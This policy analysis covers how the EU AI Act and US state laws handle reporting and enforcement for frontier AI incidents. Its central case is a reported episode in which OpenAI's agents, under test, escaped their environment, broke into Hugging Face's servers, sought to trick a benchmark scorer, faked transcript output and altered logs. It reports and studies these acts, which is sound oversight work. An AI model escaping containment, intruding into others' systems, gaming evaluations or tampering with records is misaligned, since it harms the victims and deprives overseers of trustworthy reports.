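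Arnold and Llerena applied this last branch to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which might count as deception. They might equally have used every means available without trying to hide anything, and in July the public did not know which. The exclusion probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. The requirement of greater catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and nobody was hurt. Since a company owes a report only if all these conditions hold, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the laws applied. California officials later said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from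 the AI governance research group GovAI.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in force | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | From the beginning of 2027 |
| Time to report | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Harm without injury | Reportable if it seriously damages property or the environment, or breaches fundamental-rights duties | Reportable above $1 billion, or if the model deceived its developer and showed greater catastrophic risk | Same as California |
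| Incident during a test before release | Lawyers disagree | Reportable if it meets the definition, except for deception the test was designed to bring out | Same as California |

The European definition requires much less harm than the American one, but the American text is clearer on testing. It makes an exception for one kind of evaluation, so legislators must have assumed that the law applied to others. Huxiu's commentary adds that the Illinois law expressly covers model development and that California counts retraining compute towards its threshold, though the main disclosure duties in these laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

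Neither California's law nor the EU's therefore clearly covers a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. California's law covers incidents during testing, but the harm was too small to qualify. The harm may be large enough under EU law, but that law may not apply to testing. A law that combined the European list of harms with the American approach to testing would have covered the break-in, provided the list also included serious intrusions that leave little lasting damage.

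### What would settle the question

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption. He told MLex that a promise to look at each case is "not enough for legal certainty". The Commission could respond quickly by revising its guidelines. To be useful, the revision would have to cover three situations that the current guidelines leave open: a model that leaves its test environment, a released model that the company tests with its safeguards off, and a model that the company uses only internally. Companies could still challenge the Commission's interpretation, but the Commission would find it hard to adopt a narrower one later.

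Signatories to a revised Code could promise to report any intrusion into an outsider's systems by a model under test, whether or not Article 55 requires it. That would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta, which has not signed it.

Only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of the present text. A case could reach them if the Commission fined a provider for failing to report an incident during testing and the provider appealed. A dispute over a request for information might reach them sooner. If a company cited Article 2(8) to refuse questions about an unreleased model, the Commission could fine it, and an appeal would force the judges to decide how far the exemption extends. Neither has happened. The two sides have little reason to go to court while companies report without conceding that they must and the Commission accepts their reports without naming a legal basis.

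An amendment would be the surest solution. GovAI recommends that reporting rules in the EU and the American states expressly include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In the EU, legislators could settle whether testing counts by adding such a rule to Article 55(1)(c) and stating that it applies despite Article 2(8). They would also have to add serious unauthorised access to computer systems to the harms in Article 3(49). Otherwise a company could accept that its tests are covered and still argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face was not serious enough to report.

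## What providers' documents reveal

The AI Office receives Frameworks and Model Reports in confidence, so outsiders cannot judge their quality. Companies also choose to publish some documents, such as safety frameworks, accounts of incidents, and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and limits. Outsiders can use these to make some guesses about the confidential files. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of self-reporting, because OpenAI and outside investigators each published a report on it.

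### How outsiders grade the companies

No independent study seems to have scored companies' documents against the Code of Practice. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six domains. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, each choosing how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades.

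| Company | Signed the Code? | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | B- |
| Meta | No | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | D- |

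Whether a provider signed the Code is a poor guide to its grade. Meta refused to sign and still ranks above xAI and Mistral. Mistral got an F for safety frameworks because it has published none, but the Code requires signatories to publish their Frameworks only when publication is "necessary". Mistral may have sent the AI Office a good Framework, or it may have no model that requires one.

The Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A low grade is therefore weak evidence about what documentation the AI Office holds, while a high grade is somewhat better evidence because experts read a real document and found substance in it. Part of the information-sharing grade has little to do with disclosure, since its ten indicators include whether a company answered the Institute's survey and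 whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, covers a narrower subject, how much companies disclose about their models. The evidence suits this subject better, because a company's failure to disclose something is itself a finding. But because the index covers only disclosure, even a perfect score would show nothing about the quality of a confidential report.

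### What companies said about reporting before the summer

One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators covers serious incident reporting, but it has no grade of its own because the experts graded only whole domains. In the previous edition, from late 2025, the Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American companies. By June 2026 it had found one, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which refers to both the EU AI Act and California's law, describes how staff detect possible incidents and puts an "AI Incident Commander" in charge of the response.

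Google said only that it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Meta planned to give authorities summaries of its risk assessments for internal use, as appropriate. The researchers found nothing from xAI or Mistral.

OpenAI answered in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. This is odd, because OpenAI had signed the Code, which commits it to a process for reporting incidents to the AI Office. The question may have covered only warnings about dangerous capabilities, or whoever filled in the survey may not have counted legal duties. Even without a public policy, OpenAI informed the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in within a day or so of linking its models to it, if the officials' account is right.

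### Published documents beside the confidential ones

The Institute's experts did not use the Code as their grading standard, but some of their criticisms concern things it requires. Under the Code, a Framework must have measurable risk tiers and explain who is responsible for systemic risk. The experts urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their published thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. They could not tell which body inside Google can stop a release independently of its executives.

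The confidential Frameworks that companies sent to the AI Office are probably vague in similar places to the published versions. The companies may have removed sensitive details before publishing, but a threshold seldom needs such protection, and a company with precise limits would gain credit by publishing them. However, the experts may have asked for more than the Code does, since a threshold can be measurable without being a number.

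One part of the required contents of Model Reports can be compared with what is public. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to specify how they intend the model to behave: the principles it should follow, which of them take priority, the topics on which it should refuse to help, and the system prompt. The Future of Life Institute recorded what three signatories had published about their leading models by June 2026.

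| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | A "constitution" with four ranked priorities | A Model Spec of about 28,000 words, with five levels of authority | No detailed specification |
| System prompt | Published for the website and mobile apps, but not for other companies' access to the model, and without the descriptions of its tools | Not published | Not published |

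The AI Office should therefore learn more than the public about all three, and most about Google's model. xAI does publish system prompts. It began doing so after two unauthorised changes in 2025, one of which led its chatbot Grok to make racially charged statements.

A system card overlaps mainly with the Model Report's test results and safeguards. A company has no obligation to put the rest of the report in a card, such as random samples from each evaluation, the access it gave to outside evaluators, the conditions under which its case for release would fail, and its plans for the next six months. A well-written card can give outsiders the company's conclusions and much of its evidence, but little that would help them check either.

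It is hard to establish whether any signatory has published a summary under Measure 10.2. The measure does not require a company to label the summary as such, so a system card with high-level results and safeguards could count as one, even if the company would have published it anyway. Anthropic's compliance framework is the most likely to be a Framework summary, because it names the Act. The Institute recorded which companies had signed the Code, but not whether they had published summaries.

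### Two reports on one break-in

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, published a separate analysis the same day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the separate analysis is 91.

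OpenAI invited three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, and did not pay them. They worked at its premises for six days in total, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could redact the text, but the investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

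Their main correction concerned motive. The agents were being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how its automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood member of the team, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to generate the answer to any task, so they did not need to steal answers. They worried, mistakenly, that the scorer would fail them for cheating. In July The Decoder, like much of the press, reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. OpenAI's August report still said they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold "solutions relevant to their assigned evaluation tasks". That account was incomplete but not false, because some agents did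 want solutions to particular tasks.

On the investigators' account, a regulator who wants to prevent a repeat should ask how companies describe the scoring to their models and whether the tasks can be solved at all. A regulator who thought the agents wanted answers would instead tell other companies to hide their answers better. OpenAI's own findings also point toward the investigators' account. Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from the hardest 22 per cent, and that both the benchmark's designers and the models suspected some of these were impossible.

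Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The Code requires the root cause analysis to cover the inputs, so the public report would fall short of the Code on this point, though it describes the sequence of events in more detail than the Code requires. OpenAI may have given the prompt to the Commission. The report also leaves out the names of the unreleased model and one of the outside organisations whose service the agents used.

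The investigators also found that some agents had learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7 per cent, contained such false output. All the examples the team saw were tests that a reader could easily spot. Agents also altered some activity logs, but the team saw no successful change to the records from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. Even so, every incident report depends on the company's logs, and the Code asks the company only to describe them, not to explain how it checked that the model had not tampered with them.

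### Which model did what

The duty to report may depend on whether GPT-5.6 Sol helped to break into Hugging Face or the unreleased model acted alone. The two reports together show that Sol helped. Greenblatt puts Sol's share at only roughly 5 per cent of the activity, but OpenAI reports that one of Sol's agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server, another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from another dataset.

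Sol therefore took part in the break-in itself, probably after OpenAI had released it. As a signatory, OpenAI would find it difficult to reply that it tested a different version from the one it sold, because the glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model when signatories assess risk. However, the glossary does not bind a court.

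The unreleased model accounts for nearly all the remaining activity. OpenAI built it to be persistent and to work with other agents, gave only a few staff access, and never meant to release it. Such a model might never have had a Model Report, so the public has learned more about its behaviour from the accident investigation than the AI Office would have learned from routine documents.

### What the investigators could not check

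OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. This excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators worked almost entirely on data from 7 to 13 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries.

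Most of the evidence on when OpenAI should have known comes from outside those seven days, and OpenAI is fairly frank about it. The team that noticed agents escaping onto the internet in late May also saw one using an improvised message board. In an unrelated exercise at that time, agents used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository on that company's site. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, which they advised could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, and took the server offline. Cyber tests resumed two days later.

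OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own models only after another alert, on 19 July. It says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and it admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The admission is credible because it is embarrassing. But the Code's reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware, and the public has only OpenAI's account of when that was.

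OpenAI also could not report what it had failed to notice, however honest it was. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to detect and announce the break-in. By 29 July it had published an account with lines of code and evidence from its systems, which Forlini found more technical than OpenAI's. When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that its investigation had found an OpenAI server name. A victim's records can thus confirm or contradict a company's report, but only if the victim is able to keep such records. Hugging Face is a technology company with engineers who could trace an intruder, and most victims would not have that ability.

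### Companies that look harder find more

OpenAI ran ExploitGym with its usual safeguards off to find out the most its models could do. Article 55 calls for this kind of testing, but this test led to a break-in, weeks of bad press and questions from the Commission. A company that never ran such a test would have had nothing to report, so a regulator who counts incidents may wrongly conclude that the more careful company is more dangerous.

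Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) reports that one database recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The rise may come from more harm, more use of AI or more people reporting incidents. The AI Index also finds that nearly all leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, while few publish results on tests of responsible behaviour. Companies appear more willing to publish results that help sales than results that might hurt them.

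The Code deals with thin testing by making it visible. An official with several Model Reports can compare their methods and results and see, for example, that one company tested for cyberattacks in depth and another hardly at all. Comparison can work even with public evidence, as when the Future of Life Institute noticed that xAI had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research. It works less well for a test that a company ran and then judged irrelevant, because nobody else knows the test exists.

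The Code does not reward companies for testing their models more thoroughly, and a candid report can still damage a company's reputation. OpenAI's response to the break-in included blocking ExploitGym altogether. That was prudent while the environment was insecure, but if companies conclude from this that they should run fewer demanding tests, the AI Office will receive less alarming reports about equally dangerous models.

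### Who chooses the evaluators

A company also picks the outsiders who test its models, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The signatory must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report. It must also describe there the access and resources it provided, or have the evaluators send that description directly to the AI Office.

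These rules are useful, but the Hugging Face investigation shows that the Code lets a company negotiate an evaluator's questions even though it protects the evaluator's answers. METR and Redwood took no payment and reached their own conclusions, so they would probably meet the definition. Yet OpenAI had to agree to the period and topics they covered, and the most awkward questions fell outside them. The definition also doesn't mention access, which may matter more than money to a research group because its next study may depend on the same company's goodwill.

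The duty to describe the evaluators' access partly makes up for this, since an official who reads that a team had six days and one week of data can judge how far to trust its findings. But that duty concerns evaluations for a Model Report. After a serious incident, Commitment 9 requires the signatory to investigate but does not require anyone else to take part. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood voluntarily. Its other advisers included the security firm CrowdStrike, which it retained to assist its lawyers, a role that is not meant to be independent.

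According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to go further by logging such misbehaviour systematically and having independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Independent review is the more realistic requirement for a small regulator, since three people working for six days were able to correct the account of the motive in a case the company had been studying for weeks.

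### How far random samples help

Random samples address a different problem, that a company may choose flattering examples. The Code's minimum of five from each relevant evaluation is small, but would have been of some use here. If 7.4 per cent of transcripts contained falsified output, as in the set OpenAI gave the investigators, a random sample of five would have had about a 32 per cent chance of including at least one such transcript, and a sample of 40 about a 95 per cent chance. The share across the whole evaluation may have been lower, because that set concentrated on the agents involved.

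Officials would also have to recognise the signs of a problem in the transcripts. In one falsified transcript, a command should have made the agent wait, but the result came back at once. A specialist would notice this quickly, but a reader checking whether the scoring made sense might not. Even an official who noticed one agent's odd behaviour would still be far from discovering that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, because each transcript shows only one agent's side of the work.

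Because the samples come with the Model Report, the AI Office might have received none for the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

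## How the AI Office can check what it is told

Articles 89 to 93 of the EU AI Act let officials at the AI Office receive complaints, demand documents from a company, test its model themselves and order changes to it. Article 101 lets the Commission fine companies that break the rules or obstruct the Office's checks. The Commission has had all these powers since 2 August 2026, but by early December it had publicly confirmed using only the power to demand information.

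### Complaints from customers and insiders

Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. It also lets downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, file complaints. According to Help Net Security, they must explain why they qualify, make a reasoned case that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, attach evidence where they can, and email a signed form to the Office. A complaint does not establish liability, but *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, notes that a well-supported one can give officials the factual basis for an inquiry.

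Downstream companies are well placed to report some failures. They know whether the provider sent them the documentation it owes them, and they may notice that a model behaves differently after an update. But they cannot see the provider's internal tests, and they may hesitate to complain because the complaint form is not anonymous and their own product depends on the provider. Victims of an incident have no right to complain under Article 89 unless they also build on the model. Hugging Face, for example, could not do so merely because OpenAI's models had broken into its servers.

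People who work with a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff, can report to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool. They write in any EU language through a secure inbox, where they can also follow their report's progress and answer officials' questions anonymously. The AI Office is most likely to learn of a skipped test or a delayed incident report this way, because hardly anyone outside the company would know about either.

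Anonymity protects whistleblowers less when few people know the facts they report. OpenAI gave only a few staff access to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a detailed tip about that model would have narrowed the source to a small group. Most people with such knowledge probably work in the United States, where EU rules against retaliation would be hard to enforce.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

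Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then choose to use its other powers, after informing the AI Board. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its own work.

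An alert could document a risk that officials had overlooked or preferred not to raise. But the panel cannot demand anything from a company directly, so it has to rely on published research, its members' own contacts or whatever the Office shares with it to form its initial suspicions. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, so outsiders may never learn of one.

The panel's composition also affects how much it can notice. Member states insisted on quotas that give each of them at least one expert and require 80 per cent of the members (48 of 60) to come from the EU and four associated countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that every small country could supply someone who knew enough about advanced models. He wanted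 the Commission to choose people who had uncovered models' capabilities and risks from outside the leading companies.

The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026 for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, have both long worked on the risks of advanced AI, which partly addresses Zenner's worry. The panel first met in person on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

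### Requests for information

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

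A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined for that alone. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for breaching the duties themselves. According to Mondaq, the maximum for misleading national authorities about an AI system is lower, at €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

This penalty makes formal requests more useful than informal ones. It appears to cover only answers to formal requests, so a company that voluntarily hands over a selective set of documents runs less risk. In answering a formal request, a company that ran its tests properly could still be fined for leaving out those with embarrassing results. But the Commission must first discover that something is missing and then show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

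### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It may do this to check compliance when a provider's answers to a request for information are insufficient. It may also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, and in that case the Act does not require it to ask for information first. The Commission can demand access through the programming interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, and it can fine a provider that refuses access.

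Officials could use this power to verify much of a Model Report. If a company claims that its model fails nine out of ten tasks in a set of hacking exercises, testers can run the same exercises and count the failures. They can also check whether a safeguard stops the requests it is meant to stop, or try methods the company didn't think of. But testing shows only what a model can do now. Officials would need messages, logs and people's recollections to establish when OpenAI's staff first suspected their own agents of the July attack.

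It is unclear how far officials can question staff about a model. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' employees during investigations. Mondaq describes that power, and inspections of premises, only for AI systems that the Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot a company built on its own model. For models, it mentions only evaluations and requests for information. OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model involved no such system.

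The AI Office can also fail to get access for reasons outside the company's control. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again. If American law forbids a company to share a model, the company could argue that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent. The Commission might defeat that argument in court, but by then customers would have been using the model for a long time.

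### Orders and fines

Article 93 lists what the Commission can require of a provider once it has found a problem:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
- restricting the model's availability in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it.

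Article 93(1)(a), as adopted in 2024, does not mention Article 55, which sets out the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 without testing its model, but it must evaluate the model before it can order new safeguards. The power to test models is therefore essential to the rules on systemic risk, though it requires more staff and expertise than the Commission's other powers.

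A company can avoid an order by offering to make changes during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This would be quicker than a contested decision, although the public might learn little about what went wrong.

For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the 3 per cent ceiling for fines exceeds €15 million, so it is the limit that applies to the largest providers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

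### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, a spokesman told Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 others had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The companies in the copyright group had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mondaq gives "more than 30" for this group alone, probably mistaking the total for the size of the group.

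The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen described them in remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October and mentioned them again in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. According to Constantin's report of the remarks to the Panel, the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The Commission would probably not have asked this so directly before the summer's break-ins.

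Virkkunen told Portuguese reporters in November that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That goes further than Article 55, which does not say who must do the testing. Only the Code requires outside experts. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that its own staff ran adequate tests, and the Office would have to show otherwise.

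Along with the questions, the Commission sent guidance on how companies should carry out such evaluations. This was sensible because Virkkunen said models had become so advanced that they were increasingly difficult to assess. If the companies follow the same guidance, officials can compare their answers more easily. By November the companies had replied to this first round of questions, and the Office was analysing the replies.

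### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose voluntary documents had not satisfied the AI Office. Constantin relayed the report in The Next Web without independently verifying it.

The Commission can investigate by demanding information without opening formal proceedings, and it has publicly confirmed only such demands. Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that both companies had received requests. She has not said publicly that their voluntary documents fell short, but her remarks in Lisbon a month later suggest that the Office wanted much more than it had.

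She told reporters there that the Office had sent both companies further questions on Friday 6 November, this time specifically about the incidents. Officials wanted to know how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, and which models were responsible. A Commission spokesperson added that officials were also asking how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

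Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Its sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, dated the questions about the break-ins to October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she gave it herself a few days after the event. The Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

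| Date in 2026 | Event | Has the Commission confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | Requests go to more than 30 companies | Yes |
| By 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic are among the recipients | Yes |
| By 14 October | The Office finds the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient | No |
| 6 November | Both companies receive further questions about the incidents | Yes |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies | It has confirmed the replies but apparently not the date |
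| December, or January 2027 | Formal proceedings open against both companies | No |

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) gives the date of the replies and reports that each company had received two requests. As of early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, order or fine against either company.

Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It would then not have to prove that the break-ins were serious incidents, but it would still have to overcome the exemption for testing unreleased models. It could also argue that the companies answered its requests badly. If the requests were lawful, that charge would not depend on whether the companies' tests fell under the Act.

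### Staff and political backing

The AI Office employed around 125 people in early October 2026, but some of them work on innovation and other policies rather than supervising models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. AP reported a few days later that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 people, fewer than the 100 safety staff that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for.

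If ten companies had advanced models, a unit of 36 would have between three and four people for each, even if no one worked on incident reports or complaints. That may be enough to read the files carefully, but it is unlikely to be enough to test the models as well, particularly if several companies release new ones in the same month. The Office can hire outside help, and the European Commission has invited tenders for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract to evaluate the safety and security of agents. The Office will need evaluators who do not depend on the companies it oversees for access.

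The skills of the AI Office's staff matter more than their number. Only three outside investigators worked on the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, but they were expert at reading agents' transcripts. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that the Office needed technical staff, operational independence and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, wanted "far more people and technical expertise".

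Political backing may be the scarcest of these. The EU official who spoke about Mythos also admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on American technology. The Office is part of the Commission, so the people who would decide whether to fine OpenAI also have to deal with President Trump over trade. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had asked many questions, but officials would not disclose the answers.

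### Telling a full report from a thin one

The AI Office can probably recognise an incomplete report, but it has not yet shown that it can tell whether a report that looks complete is accurate. The Code lists what Model Reports and incident reports must contain, so officials can check each item. They can also compare companies, since about ten have answered questions on the same three subjects. If most describe how much access they gave outside evaluators and one offers only generalities, officials will notice and can ask again, this time with the threat of a fine.

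Accuracy is harder to check because officials need something to compare the report with. They could check claims about a model's abilities by running their own tests. Records from a data centre could help them check claims about training compute, but Article 91 covers only providers of models, so officials would normally have to get such records through the company they are checking. To check an account of an incident, they need the company's logs and, ideally, the victim's. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, the letter asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results in particular. Those are the best claims to start with, because officials could check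 both without relying on anyone's memory.

None of this reveals an incident that the company has missed. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The reports were too incomplete for officials to count the incidents themselves, so in November they had to ask two companies how many there had been, although Virkkunen said she knew of incidents at other companies too.

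The companies' replies give the Office its first good chance to check such a count. It can compare them with the reports it already holds, press coverage, and what victims in Europe recorded. If the Office finds an incident that a company left out, the Commission can ask whether the company concealed it or never noticed it. Concealment would justify a fine for a misleading answer. A company that never noticed the incident would have a better defence against that charge, but it would have to explain how it monitors its models, which the Commission also asked about in August.

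## How the record could lead to stronger rules

An accurate count of incidents would change the rules only if officials used it to justify a measure, and most measures would also need other institutions to agree or at least not object. The available measures range from an order against one model to an amendment of the Act, and they need different kinds of evidence.

### The available steps

| Step | Who decides | Who must comply | Evidence needed |
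|---|---|---|---|
| Order or fine against one company | Commission | That company | Facts about its model or conduct that would stand up in court |
| Revised Code of Practice | Drafters and signatories, with the Commission and the AI Board judging the result | Companies that sign | Signs that a measure in the Code is missing or does not work |
| Delegated act on the compute threshold or the documentation annexes | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | All providers concerned | Technical developments that have made the present text out of date |
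| Common rules in place of a code | Commission, with a committee of member states | All providers concerned | A finding that the Code is inadequate |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Everyone the new text covers | A case that persuades a majority in both |

Strong documentation on one company may be enough to justify an order or a fine, but revising the Code requires evidence of a pattern across companies, which the AI Office is best placed to collect. If six companies reported that agents had left their test environments, and none had foreseen this in its Model Report, the Code's rules on risk assessment would need revising.

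The AI Office can also tighten the Code without redrafting it. In a recital to the Code's safety chapter, signatories accept that they must read the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. Guidance on containing agents during tests would therefore affect what signatories have to do, though companies that haven't signed the Code could more easily ignore it.

The Commission has three relevant powers to adopt delegated acts. Under Article 51(3), it can change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, to keep pace with technology. Model Reports normally cover only models above the threshold. They could show that many of these models are fairly harmless and that the threshold should rise, as the Code's chairs want, but they could hardly show that it should fall. Evidence that smaller models have become dangerous would have to come from the Office's own tests, the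 Scientific Panel or outside researchers.

Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annex XI, which lists what providers must include in a model's technical documentation. The Commission could use this power to require providers to record any occasion when a model left its test environment. Unlike a change to the Code of Practice, which Meta has not signed, this requirement would bind Meta. But the article allows changes only "in light of evolving technological developments", providers would still hand over the documentation only on request, and a model that never reaches the market needs no documentation.

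Under the amended Article 97, as published by the Future of Life Institute, these powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either institution can also revoke them at any time. The Commission must report on the powers at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the start of November 2028.

Under Article 56, the Commission can adopt binding common rules if it finds the Code inadequate. It could also have done so if nobody had finished a code by 2 August 2025. It would adopt the rules through an implementing act, a type of secondary law on which a committee of member states votes. The rules would also apply to companies that refused to sign the Code. But they could only spell out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so they could not bring testing within the Act if Article 2(8) excludes it.

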